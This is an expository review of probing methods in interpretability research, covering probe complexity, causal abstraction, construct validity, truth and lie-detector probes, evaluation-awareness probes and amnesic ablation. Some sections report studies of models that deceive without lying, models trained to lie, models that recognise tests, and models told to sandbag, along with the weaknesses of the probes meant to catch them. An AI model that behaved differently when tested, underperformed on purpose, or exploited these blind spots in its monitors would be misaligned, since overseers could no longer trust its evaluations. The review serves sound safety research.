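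Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, a measure of how large the matrix is. For probes with hidden layers, they shuffled the training labels and measured how many the probe could memorise.

When probe complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, very simple probes did best on one-hot vectors, which only show which word is present. On part-of-speech tagging in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors together outperformed BERT at every level of complexity. Part of this may be an artefact, because Pimentel and colleagues trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe but counted only the probe's weights. The vectors could grow while the weights shrank, making the probe look simpler than it was.

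"Pareto Probing" concludes that part-of-speech tagging is too easy to be informative, since a dictionary built from the training data correctly tagged 86% of English words. The paper therefore tests a harder task, finding every word's grammatical parent. It plots the best accuracy reached at each level of probe complexity and summarises each representation by the area under this frontier. For English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. For Marathi, fastText was still slightly ahead, 0.27 to 0.25.

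When two frontiers cross, the researcher still has to make a judgement, because which one has the larger area can depend on where the plot stops. Suppose a probe on layer A reaches 85% accuracy at ranks 2 to 9 and 90% at higher ranks, while a probe on layer B reaches 75% and 95% over the same ranges. Layer A leads by 10 points at each of the first eight ranks, for a total of 80. Layer B leads by 5 points at every later rank, for a total of 55 by rank 20 and 180 by rank 45. Layer A therefore has the larger area if the plot stops at rank 20, and layer B does if it stops at rank 45. Pimentel and colleagues recommend showing the curves along with the area, and describe measuring complexity as a very open problem.

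### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem also arises when researchers intervene on the model instead of just reading its activations. The paper is about causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

One of their tasks uses sentences like "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coin to", which should end with "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable that records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other person. To look for this variable, the researchers run the network on two sentences and convert each vector of activations into new coordinates with a reversible function called an *alignment map*. They copy the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable from the second sentence into the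 first, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. If the giver in the second sentence was named first, the network's answer for the first sentence should change from "Ana" to "Ben". The method's score is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would.

Researchers train the alignment map to make this score high, so the map's complexity matters for the same reason a probe's does. Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them.

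Sutter and colleagues prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some vector of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

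The proof assumes that every input has its own vector, so an unrestricted map can identify the input from the vector and compute the algorithm's variable. It also assumes that every output can be produced by some vector, so the map can select one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The researchers then attribute the map's computation to the network.

The theorem doesn't cover networks that can't solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested some. They gave Pythia models of four sizes random weights and trained non-linear maps on their middle layers. The swaps then produced the algorithm's answer essentially every time, for every size. These networks had learned nothing and could not complete the sentences correctly, so this result was not evidence that they used the algorithm.

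Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tested, the score of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, and was close to perfect only at the end of training. Their intuition is that the model encodes the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify this formally. They also found that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

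*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps made this mistake more likely. In one case, they made it look as if the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. But the simplest maps failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

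Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that a perfect map exists, not that training will find it. On a simpler task with a small network, the non-linear maps they trained stayed at about 50% for one of the three algorithms. A map trained on sentences with some names also did badly on sentences with other names. A researcher who tested only on familiar names would have missed this, which is a good reason to hold out whole words or topics as well as individual examples.

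### Many explanations for one small network

Choosing the simplest explanation may not solve the problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute whether exactly one of A and B is true, then searched it exhaustively for explanations.

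There are several ways to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and then whether either holds. Méloux and colleagues tested both algorithms and found perfect matches for each, 159 in total. They also searched for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers without the rest, and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

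Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one.

These numbers overstate how much some of the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, although a network could compute the same thing twice. But the two algorithms in their example have different intermediate steps, and both passed the same causal test.

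Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They also consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter. If two explanations both predict what the network does and how to change it, someone who only wants to control the network can use either, but having two is less satisfying for someone who wants to know which computation the network performs.

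Méloux and colleagues studied networks far smaller than any language model, and they acknowledge that the problem might not occur in the same form at scale. However, they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

### Simplicity as an assumption about the model

Under Sutter and colleagues' theorem, unrestricted maps can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task, so a match is informative only if the map is restricted. Researchers who choose a linear map or probe are assuming that the model encodes the variable linearly, which can be true for one property and false for another. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps only to researchers who have reason to believe that the property is encoded linearly. Others have to weigh accuracy against complexity themselves.

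Suppose a linear probe predicts whether a request is harmful with 70% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reaches 90%. The model may encode harmfulness non-linearly, or the larger probe may have learned to compute it from other information in the activations. Someone who assumes that models encode features linearly will conclude that this model barely represents harmfulness, while someone who doesn't will conclude that the model represents it well.

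Further tests can make one of these conclusions more likely. If the hidden-layer probe also gets 88% on an untrained copy of the model, it probably learned most of the task itself. If it gets only 65% on the untrained copy, but on the trained model it learns from few examples and still reaches 90% on topics it hasn't seen, a non-linear encoding is much more plausible. The linear probe's lower score would then suggest that the linearity assumption is wrong for this property.

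## Does the probe measure the property it is named after?

A simple probe can read real structure in a model's activations and still measure something other than the property in its name. The restaurant reviews in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, a study by Ayal Klein, show that even a perfect score can't rule this out. Let T be 1 if a restaurant reviewer liked the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the reviewer liked the food and 0 otherwise. Now compare two possible probe scores:

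s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1

Suppose α is 0.6. Reviews that praise the service get an s₂ of 1.6 or 1, depending on their opinion of the food, and reviews that criticise the service get 0.6 or 0. Every positive example ranks above every negative one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But if someone rewrites only the sentence about the food to reverse its opinion, s₁ stays the same and s₂ changes by 0.6. The opinion of the food is a nuisance attribute, which means it is distinct from the target but correlated with it in the data.

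Psychologists have the same problem with tests of things they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. They say a test has construct validity if the evidence supports interpreting its scores as a measure of the thing it is named after. Convergent evidence shows that the score changes when the property does, and that different measures of the property agree. Discriminant evidence shows that the score doesn't depend on other properties. For example, people who like a restaurant's food often like the service too, so even an ideal service probe will give higher scores, on average, to reviews that praise the food. We therefore need to check whether opinions of the food still affect the score among reviews with the same opinion of the service.

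### Equally accurate probes, different measurements

Klein ran this test on four pairs of target and nuisance. The first pair was service and food in restaurant reviews. The second was profession (surgeon or nurse) and gender in biographies. In the other two, the target was negative sentiment in Amazon reviews, and the nuisance was either negation (words like "not") or the first person (words like "I" and "my"). For each pair, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes on each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer and the training method.

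Klein then fed the models edited texts in which only the nuisance was meant to change. People had written the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography. Two language models judged every edit, and Klein kept those that both accepted. The main measure was

nuisance shift = average change in score when the nuisance changes ÷ average gap in score between the two target classes

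A shift of 0 means the edits had no net effect, and a shift of 1 means they moved the score as much as a change in the target would.

The training data had a strong correlation built in. For instance, 90% of reviews that praised the service also praised the food, and 90% that criticised the service also criticised the food. Nine of the Qwen service probes were statistically equivalent in AUROC to the best one, which scored 0.966. Rewriting what a reviewer thought of the food moved these probes' "service" scores more than half of the way to the other class, with nuisance shifts of 0.54 to 0.83. Gemma's equivalent probes had shifts of 0.25 to 0.63. Changing the gender in a biography shifted Qwen's occupation scores by 0.09 to 0.42, although 65 of the probes were equally accurate. Negation had little effect, with shifts of 0.03 to 0.12.

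AUROC did not reliably identify the better probes. Its rank correlation with the nuisance shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Checking that the probes responded to their target would not have identified them either, because every service probe with close to the best AUROC responded fully to edits of the opinion about the service.

As a check, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, and the scores barely changed (by a median of 0.01 to 0.06). The probes were therefore not reacting to just any change in the text, though the check is weaker for restaurant reviews, where the synonym edits were smaller than the main edits.

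### The effect of the training data

The main cause was the correlation in the probe's training data. In ordinary Amazon reviews, the first person is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. When Klein gave both nuisances the same strong correlation with sentiment in the training data, the probes relied on the first person at least as much as on negation. A nuisance can therefore contaminate a probe even if it is normally unrelated to the target.

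Klein also trained probes on data with no correlation between target and nuisance. The nuisance shift mostly disappeared for biographies and Amazon reviews, where it stayed within 0.08 of zero. For Qwen's restaurant probes it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28, but these are averages in which positive and negative changes partly cancel. The median absolute effect of a food edit was still 0.25. One likely reason is that the directions for food and service in the activations are similar, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 (1 would mean identical directions). Moving the activations along one direction therefore also moves them along the other, even when the probe's training data is balanced.

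Many researchers can't balance their data, so Klein tested an easier remedy that requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. Klein chose the probe with the highest AUROC on development examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as good service with bad food. Klein also tried adding candidate probes trained on activations with nuisance-associated directions removed. The table shows the resulting nuisance shifts for Qwen.

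| Target and nuisance | Probe with the highest overall AUROC | Best probe where they disagree | Same rule, with nuisance-removed probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Surgeon or nurse, gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Negative review, negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Negative review, first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The rule reduced average AUROC by at most 0.012, a very small loss for what it achieved. But a service probe with a shift of 0.34 is still a poor measure of service. The rule can also fail, because a score that measured only *dislike* of the food would be perfect on the examples where the two opinions disagree.

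On those examples, some of Qwen's most accurate service probes had an AUROC as low as 0.44, so they ranked reviews by service slightly worse than chance. In another test, on online comments, the most accurate toxicity probes tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

The size of the shifts is less certain than their existence. The two judges often disagreed about which edits were acceptable, and two other language models rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as changing more than they should. Klein also studied only linear probes on two fairly small models. A probe that passes may still respond to nuisances that nobody tested.

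### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth is hard to probe for because true statements also tend to be commonly believed, easy to verify and similar to sentences in textbooks. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a probe could track any of these properties instead and still do well, because researchers can only train it on statements whose truth they can label with confidence.

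They used LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta, to test a method that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced that year. They trained probes with several hidden layers on true and false statements about animals, cities and other topics, then tested them on scientific facts. Accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on which LLaMA layer the probe read. When they negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%.

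A probe for "true and contains no negation" would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time. These probes did worse, and they may have been responding partly to whether the words in a statement are related, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are with or without "not".

*Truth is Universal* (2024) offers a geometric explanation for failures like this. It describes two directions in models' activations. One points from false to true for all statements. The other does so for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. A probe that combines the two directions then has the score

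score = at + btp

where a and b are its weights on the two directions. For affirmative statements this is (a + b)t, and for negated ones it is (a − b)t. If a is 1 and b is 1.5, the probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated one wrong. Nothing in a training set of affirmative statements would discourage a large b. A classifier designed around the two directions reached 94% accuracy on simple statements, according to a post about *Truth is Universal*.

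Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They conclude that the original probes had probably not found a representation of truth. However, the 550 added negations were all about companies and made up only about 3% of the training set, so the probes were unlikely to learn how negation works in general.

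Whether a probe generalises also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers argue that the weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and that better probes would therefore not have helped. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, as a success, so a probe could succeed and still be a very poor lie detector.

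Bao and colleagues also checked that probes on a randomly initialised model did little better than chance, while probes on the trained model were perfect. But the trained model might have learned what people commonly say instead of what is true.

In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman (2025) defends probing against Levinstein and Herrmann. He accepts that a probe might track some property z* that merely correlates with the intended property z. But if the probe succeeds, he argues, the activations still carry information about z, even if only through z*. He compares this to the brain's early visual areas, which respond directly to patterns of light on the retina and so carry information about objects.

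That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the probe's name implies. A correlation between z* and z holds only for some range of inputs. A high score from Levinstein and Herrmann's probes was evidence that an affirmative statement was true, but that a negated one was false. Someone who wants a lie detector has to know which range their inputs fall in. Yetman doesn't claim otherwise, and requires separate evidence that the model uses the information before calling it a representation.

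### From truth to lies

Safety researchers often want to use a truth probe to catch a model deceiving someone, which is even further from what its labels mark. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) objects that this treats deception as the same thing as lying. Berger tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. Even a perfect truth probe would not flag those statements. Improving the probe's accuracy would not fix this, because the problem is the mismatch between its labels and its name.

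*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) retested eight linear probes on role-play conversations and found a similar mismatch. Some probes presented as deception detectors were trained on what were effectively labels for lying. The eight probes differed most in their training data. One was trained on factual statements with no surrounding conversation, and could struggle in chat.

A probe's ability to detect lies can also depend on how the model came to lie. *Did you lie?* compared four detectors, two of them activation probes, on models prompted to lie and on 13 reasoning models trained to lie. Detection of prompted lies improved as the models became more capable, but performance dropped sharply on trained-in lies for both probes and for a detector based on the model's output probabilities. A good score on prompted lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect lies the model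 tells without being asked. The probes may have partly learned to recognise a model following an instruction to lie.

### Probes for whether a model thinks it is being tested

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Asking the model whether it is being tested could reveal the test, so researchers have turned to probes. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from six datasets, each containing two kinds of example. For each dataset, at each of the model's 80 layers, they subtracted the average activations for one kind from those for the other. Their preferred probe came from contrasting the answers "Yes" and "No" to questions like "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?"

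Nguyen and colleagues scored the probes on a benchmark of prompts labelled as testing or deployment and kept the best layer for each dataset. The six AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The preferred probe scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They concluded that the probe had found meaningful features of evaluation awareness and not spurious correlations. They then applied it to existing tests of deception. It classified 94% of the prompts in a sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) dataset and all the prompts in an insider-trading dataset as test-like. They took this as a sign that the model already represents such tests as artificial.

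Noël (2026) casts doubt on this kind of inference in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. The "testing" prompts in the same benchmark are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" prompts are requests from real users. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choices" for testing and "write" for deployment. Prompt length and special characters were therefore much too weak as controls.

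This doesn't prove that Nguyen and colleagues' probe tracks the format. As Noël says, the word classifier was trained on the benchmark's labels and the probes were not, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But some of Nguyen and colleagues' observations fit that explanation. Prompts that their probe classified as tests often had more structured formatting, and the probe mistook real users' maths problems for tests. A better check would use tests written to look like casual requests, and real requests that look like exam questions.

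The comparison with the random direction also favored the probe. Nguyen and colleagues chose the best of 80 layers for the probe using the same benchmark on which they reported its score, but tested the random direction at only one layer. Noël built a stricter control for a different study's probes by shuffling the labels used to define the direction and then taking the best layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published probe's result was equivalent to an AUROC of 0.69, while the shuffled version averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the prompts were formatted.

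Noël's main experiment tested for convergent evidence using 36 probes, all named after evaluation awareness. Each probe paired one of six ways of announcing an evaluation with one of six ways of describing ordinary use, wrapped around identical task text. If the probes all measured evaluation awareness, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Across four Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the correlation between a probe's score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 probes and negative for 15. Depending on the wording they chose, a researcher could have concluded that larger models are more aware of being tested or that they are less aware.

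Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Testing on more prompts would hardly help, because most of the disagreement came from how each model responded to each wording. Noël estimates that a fair comparison would need about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published results suggest. These figures come from only four models. In follow-up tests on two other families, the wording still changed the sign of the trend, but the reliability of the scores varied a lot.

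Some earlier findings hold up when rechecked. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rises with model size across 15 models, with a correlation of 0.600. When Noël subtracted the advantage gained by picking the best layer, the correlation fell only to 0.561. Noël could apply no other correction to those models, so the trend might still depend on the wording of the prompts. Manek's claim that the best layer moves with model size did not hold up, because resampling the test prompts typically moved the best layer across a quarter of the network.

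The models may well represent whether they are being tested, and Noël doesn't deny it. The 36 directions were somewhat similar across wordings, with an average cosine of 0.37. But two directions built with the same wording from different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, so each probe's direction depended far more on its wording than on the tasks used to build it.

### What the score tracks and what the model computes

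All of these tests change the text and measure the effect on the score. They show what the score tracks in the input, which Klein explicitly distinguishes from what the model computes with it.

A probe can be a valid measure of something that the model doesn't use in that form. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes, and he buys shares based on his own beliefs. Similarly, a probe could turn a model's activations into an excellent measure of truth even if the model used them quite differently.

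A probe can also measure its named property poorly and still be a good guide to the model. Suppose a model recommends restaurants based on an estimate of service that rises when the food is good. The estimate is T + 0.6N, where T is the quality of the service and N is the quality of the food. If a service probe found this quantity, replacing it with a probe that tracked service alone would improve the measurement but make the explanation worse. Editing the reviews wouldn't settle which quantity the model uses, because an edit could change both the probe's score and the recommendation even if the model doesn't use what the probe measures.

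Nguyen and colleagues told Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then added their probes' directions to its activations to see if it would stop underperforming. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence in the prompt suggesting that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. They suspect that Llama doesn't use these representations when it underperforms on request, though they tried only two strengths in each direction.

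## Does the model use the information that the probe reads?

Nguyen and colleagues added a direction to Llama's activations and observed its behaviour to test whether the model used a representation. Other researchers remove a direction instead. Both tests can give misleading results, and a toy model with two features can show how.

### A toy model with two features

Suppose a model computes two numbers, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and then answers "yes" or "no". In the first version of the model, the answer is "yes" when a is +1 and "no" when a is −1, whatever b is. In our data, b equals a in 95% of inputs. A probe that reads only b therefore predicts the model's answers with 95% accuracy, but setting b to zero never changes an answer.

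In the second version, the answer is the sign of a + b, and the two features always agree, so the sum is +2 or −2. Setting b to zero leaves +1 or −1, which has the same sign, so again no answer changes, even though this model uses b in every decision. Setting a to zero wouldn't change any answers either, because b would then determine the sign. Removing the answer requires setting both to zero.

A probe can be very accurate on a feature that the model ignores, and ablating a feature that the model uses can have no effect. Zeroing b gives exactly the same result in both versions.

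### Properties that a model encodes but doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) deliberately set up a case like the first version. They trained small networks on natural language inference, where the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Even if a probe could read the tense of a sentence from such a network, that would not show that the network uses tense to compare the sentences.

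To test this, they trained some networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense never varied in this training set, so it could not help a network choose between the three answers. They trained other networks on the same number of pairs from the full dataset, and then trained probes for tense on the activations of both groups of networks.

The probes did about equally well. For one type of network, accuracy was 82.8% when tense had been useless in training and 82.9% when it hadn't, with chance at 50%. Ravichander and colleagues repeated the comparison for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and for whether its object was. Across four types of network and all three properties, making the property useless never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than three percentage points.

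Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. Replacing these with random vectors lowered accuracy on tense from 82.5% to 61.4% for the same type of network. That is still above chance, and accuracy again depended little on whether tense had been useful in training.

An artificial task gave a similar result. The networks had to determine whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, but this did not affect the correct answer. Probes could still identify which strings contained a "c" much more often than chance, although less often when the network had fewer activations.

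These experiments show that the networks didn't need the property, which is slightly weaker than showing that they ignored it. A network trained only on past-tense verbs might react to a present-tense one in some accidental way, and nobody intervened on the activations to check. But the experiments are strong evidence that a probe's accuracy doesn't measure what a task requires.

### Making BERT forget a property

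In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing directly whether a model uses a property for a task by removing that property from its activations. If the model uses the property, it should become worse at the task.

Removing a single direction is simple. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

h′ = h − (h · w)w

and the original probe's score is now the same for every input. But another probe may find the property in a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used a method called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear probe, removes the directions that the probe uses, trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Removing 12 coarse part-of-speech tags from BERT took 22 rounds and 264 directions, out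 of the 768 activations that BERT has for each token.

Deleting 264 directions might damage a model regardless of what information they contain, so the researchers also deleted 264 random directions. If this did as much damage, they did not count the original result as evidence that the model uses the property. In a second control, they gave BERT the correct labels for the property after the removal and retrained its output layer. If BERT's performance recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

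The table shows how often BERT's final layer still produced the right word. The input included the word in this experiment, so BERT was right 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy, with the most common label's share (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
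| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Coarse part of speech is the clearest case of information that BERT uses. Removing it lowered BERT's score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Probes read the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing that information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal (0.085), though six properties are too few to say much about the correlation in general.

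They also hid each word from BERT and made it guess the word from context, as in its training. Removing coarse part of speech then lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%. The drop was much larger for determiners, such as "the" (82% to 17%), than for nouns (43% to 34%). BERT's guesses changed from words like "and" and "of" to "rotate" and "say". These details make it more believable that the removal affected grammar and didn't just add noise.

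The results for grammatical relations are much weaker. When the words were hidden, INLP removed everything in the activations before it finished, and random removal lowered accuracy by just as much. Even when the words were visible, INLP removed 738 of the layer's 768 directions, and giving the labels back restored accuracy to only 74%.

Later layers can also rebuild a property that was removed from an early layer. After part of speech was removed at any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered it to within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. INLP does not remove information that is encoded non-linearly. Elazar and colleagues advise caution about interpreting what they removed in causal terms.

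### When removal hits the wrong target

The probes that guide the removal have the same weaknesses as other probes, and in particular may read something that correlates with the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show how this affects the test, using a hypothetical model whose activations have only two coordinates, p for someone's profession and g for their gender. The model predicts the profession from the sign of p alone. It doesn't use gender, so removing gender shouldn't change its predictions.

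Suppose profession and gender are correlated in the data, and the gender probe ends up with the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Removing that direction changes the profession coordinate to

p′ = 0.64p − 0.48g

For someone with p = 1 and g = 2, the new value is −0.32, so the model now predicts the wrong profession. For someone with p = 1 and g = −2, the new value is 1.6, and the prediction is still right. The model ignored gender before the removal, but the removal has made it depend on gender. Its accuracy falls, and a researcher using amnesic probing would take the fall as evidence that the model had already been using gender.

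Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can slant even if g by itself predicts gender perfectly. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance between the dividing line and the closest examples. If profession helps to separate just those closest examples, a slanted line has a wider margin than a straight one, so training selects the slanted line even though both are 100% accurate.

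They then tested this with RoBERTa. They trained classifiers on data where an irrelevant attribute never varied, so the classifiers could not have learned to use it, and then used INLP to remove that attribute. One classifier decided whether two sentences contradict each other, and its irrelevant attribute was the presence of words like "no" and "never". This classifier eventually fell to random guessing if the attribute had any correlation with contradiction in the data used for the removal, but not if it had none. Two classifiers for tweets fell below 60% accuracy in the same way.

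Deleting random directions wouldn't expose this error, because random directions don't tend to align with the features that the task needs. Giving the labels back is more promising, because gender labels won't restore a model's lost information about profession, except to the extent that the two are correlated. The best protection is probably to remove the correlation from the probe's training data, as Klein did for the restaurant reviews, but that requires knowing which attributes to balance.

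More precise removal methods also help. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP with two alternatives on three tasks. On two of them, deleting random directions harmed the model more than INLP did, so the test could not have shown that the model used the property. This did not happen with either alternative.

### Incomplete removal and collateral damage

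A good intervention changes the target property completely and leaves everything else unchanged. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They gave BERT sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where it has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural. The property that should stay unchanged was whether the noun just before the gap ("keys") is singular or plural, which doesn't affect the correct verb form.

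Canby and colleagues trained separate "validation probes" for the two properties, on different data and with the correlation between the properties removed. They applied these probes to the activations after each intervention. Completeness measures how close the intervention came to its goal. If the aim was to switch the subject from singular to plural, the goal is a probability of 1 for "plural". A validation probe that gives "plural" 0.9 is 0.1 short of that, so completeness is 0.9. If the aim was to erase the subject's number, the goal is a probability of 0.5 for each. A validation probe that still gives "singular" 0.8 is 0.3 away from the goal, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. A second score measures how little the output of the other property's validation probe changed. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of the two scores reliability. They use it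 so that an intervention that does nothing can't get a good score.

The table gives four of the methods they tested on BERT's last layer, each at its best setting.

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Other property unchanged | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear) | switch the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (non-linear) | switch the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (linear) | erase the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
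| RLACE (linear) | erase the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

INLP, the method behind amnesic probing, was far from complete. AlterRep did much better with the same probes. It pushes the activations to the other side of each probe's dividing line, whereas INLP flattens them onto it. The non-linear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was ahead only in the last three layers.

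INLP's low score may be partly an artefact. Canby and colleagues point out that a validation probe was never trained on activations with grammatical number erased, because every English noun is singular or plural. We can say what BERT's activations should look like if "boy" became "boys", but not if "boy" had no number. A probe that makes a confident prediction from such activations might be extrapolating badly. This is also a problem for amnesic probing, because the model's later layers were never trained on such activations either.

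These results come from one small model and one grammatical task. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B to compare a new method with AlterRep, FGSM and one other method.

### Why ablating one direction doesn't test necessity

Many studies skip the repeated rounds of INLP, remove only the direction that their probe found, and use the change in performance to judge whether the model needed the information. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that the information usually remains in the model after this removal, so neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether the model needed it.

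Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a new probe trained on the altered activations reads the second copy perfectly. Performance collapses if the model's later layers use the first copy, but doesn't change if they use the second. In both cases, the experiment shows which copy the model uses, but not whether it needs y.

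Jiang checked for this in small networks trained on three tasks: tracking whether a string had contained an odd or even number of 1s, tracking how deeply brackets were nested, and combining a series of reorderings. After ablating the probe's direction, he trained a new probe on the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The ablation still reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third on the bracket task, and by less than 5% on the other two. From these drops alone, someone could have concluded that the networks need information about bracket depth but not about whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

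He then removed more directions, as INLP does, for up to 100 rounds. On the odd-or-even and reordering tasks, this destroyed between 78% and 98% of the networks' performance above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Removing the same number of random directions destroyed at most 4%. So the networks had been relying on these representations, and the first ablations had tiny effects because of the spare copies.

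The results on the bracket task are harder to interpret because the procedure always removed the maximum of 100 directions, from layers with only 128 activations. Removing 100 random directions also destroyed 31% to 64% of performance. Jiang therefore compares the results at 32 directions. For a transformer, removing 32 probe directions destroyed 83% of its performance, while removing 32 random ones destroyed 4%.

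One run resembled the first version of the toy model. After 23 directions were removed from a layer of a Mamba network, no linear probe at that layer could decode whether the count was odd or even, but the network solved the task as well as before. This is about the best evidence an ablation can give that a model doesn't need the linear information at a layer. However, it was a single run, and the network may have kept a non-linear copy of the information.

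Complete removal was much harder in pretrained models. Even when up to 256 directions could be removed, linear probes failed in only 4 of 16 runs on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Probes also did best at a different layer from the one where ablating the probe's direction did the most harm. On the bracket task in Pythia, the probe did best at layer 11, but ablating its direction at layer 7 caused the largest drop.

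### Which parts of a probe does the model use?

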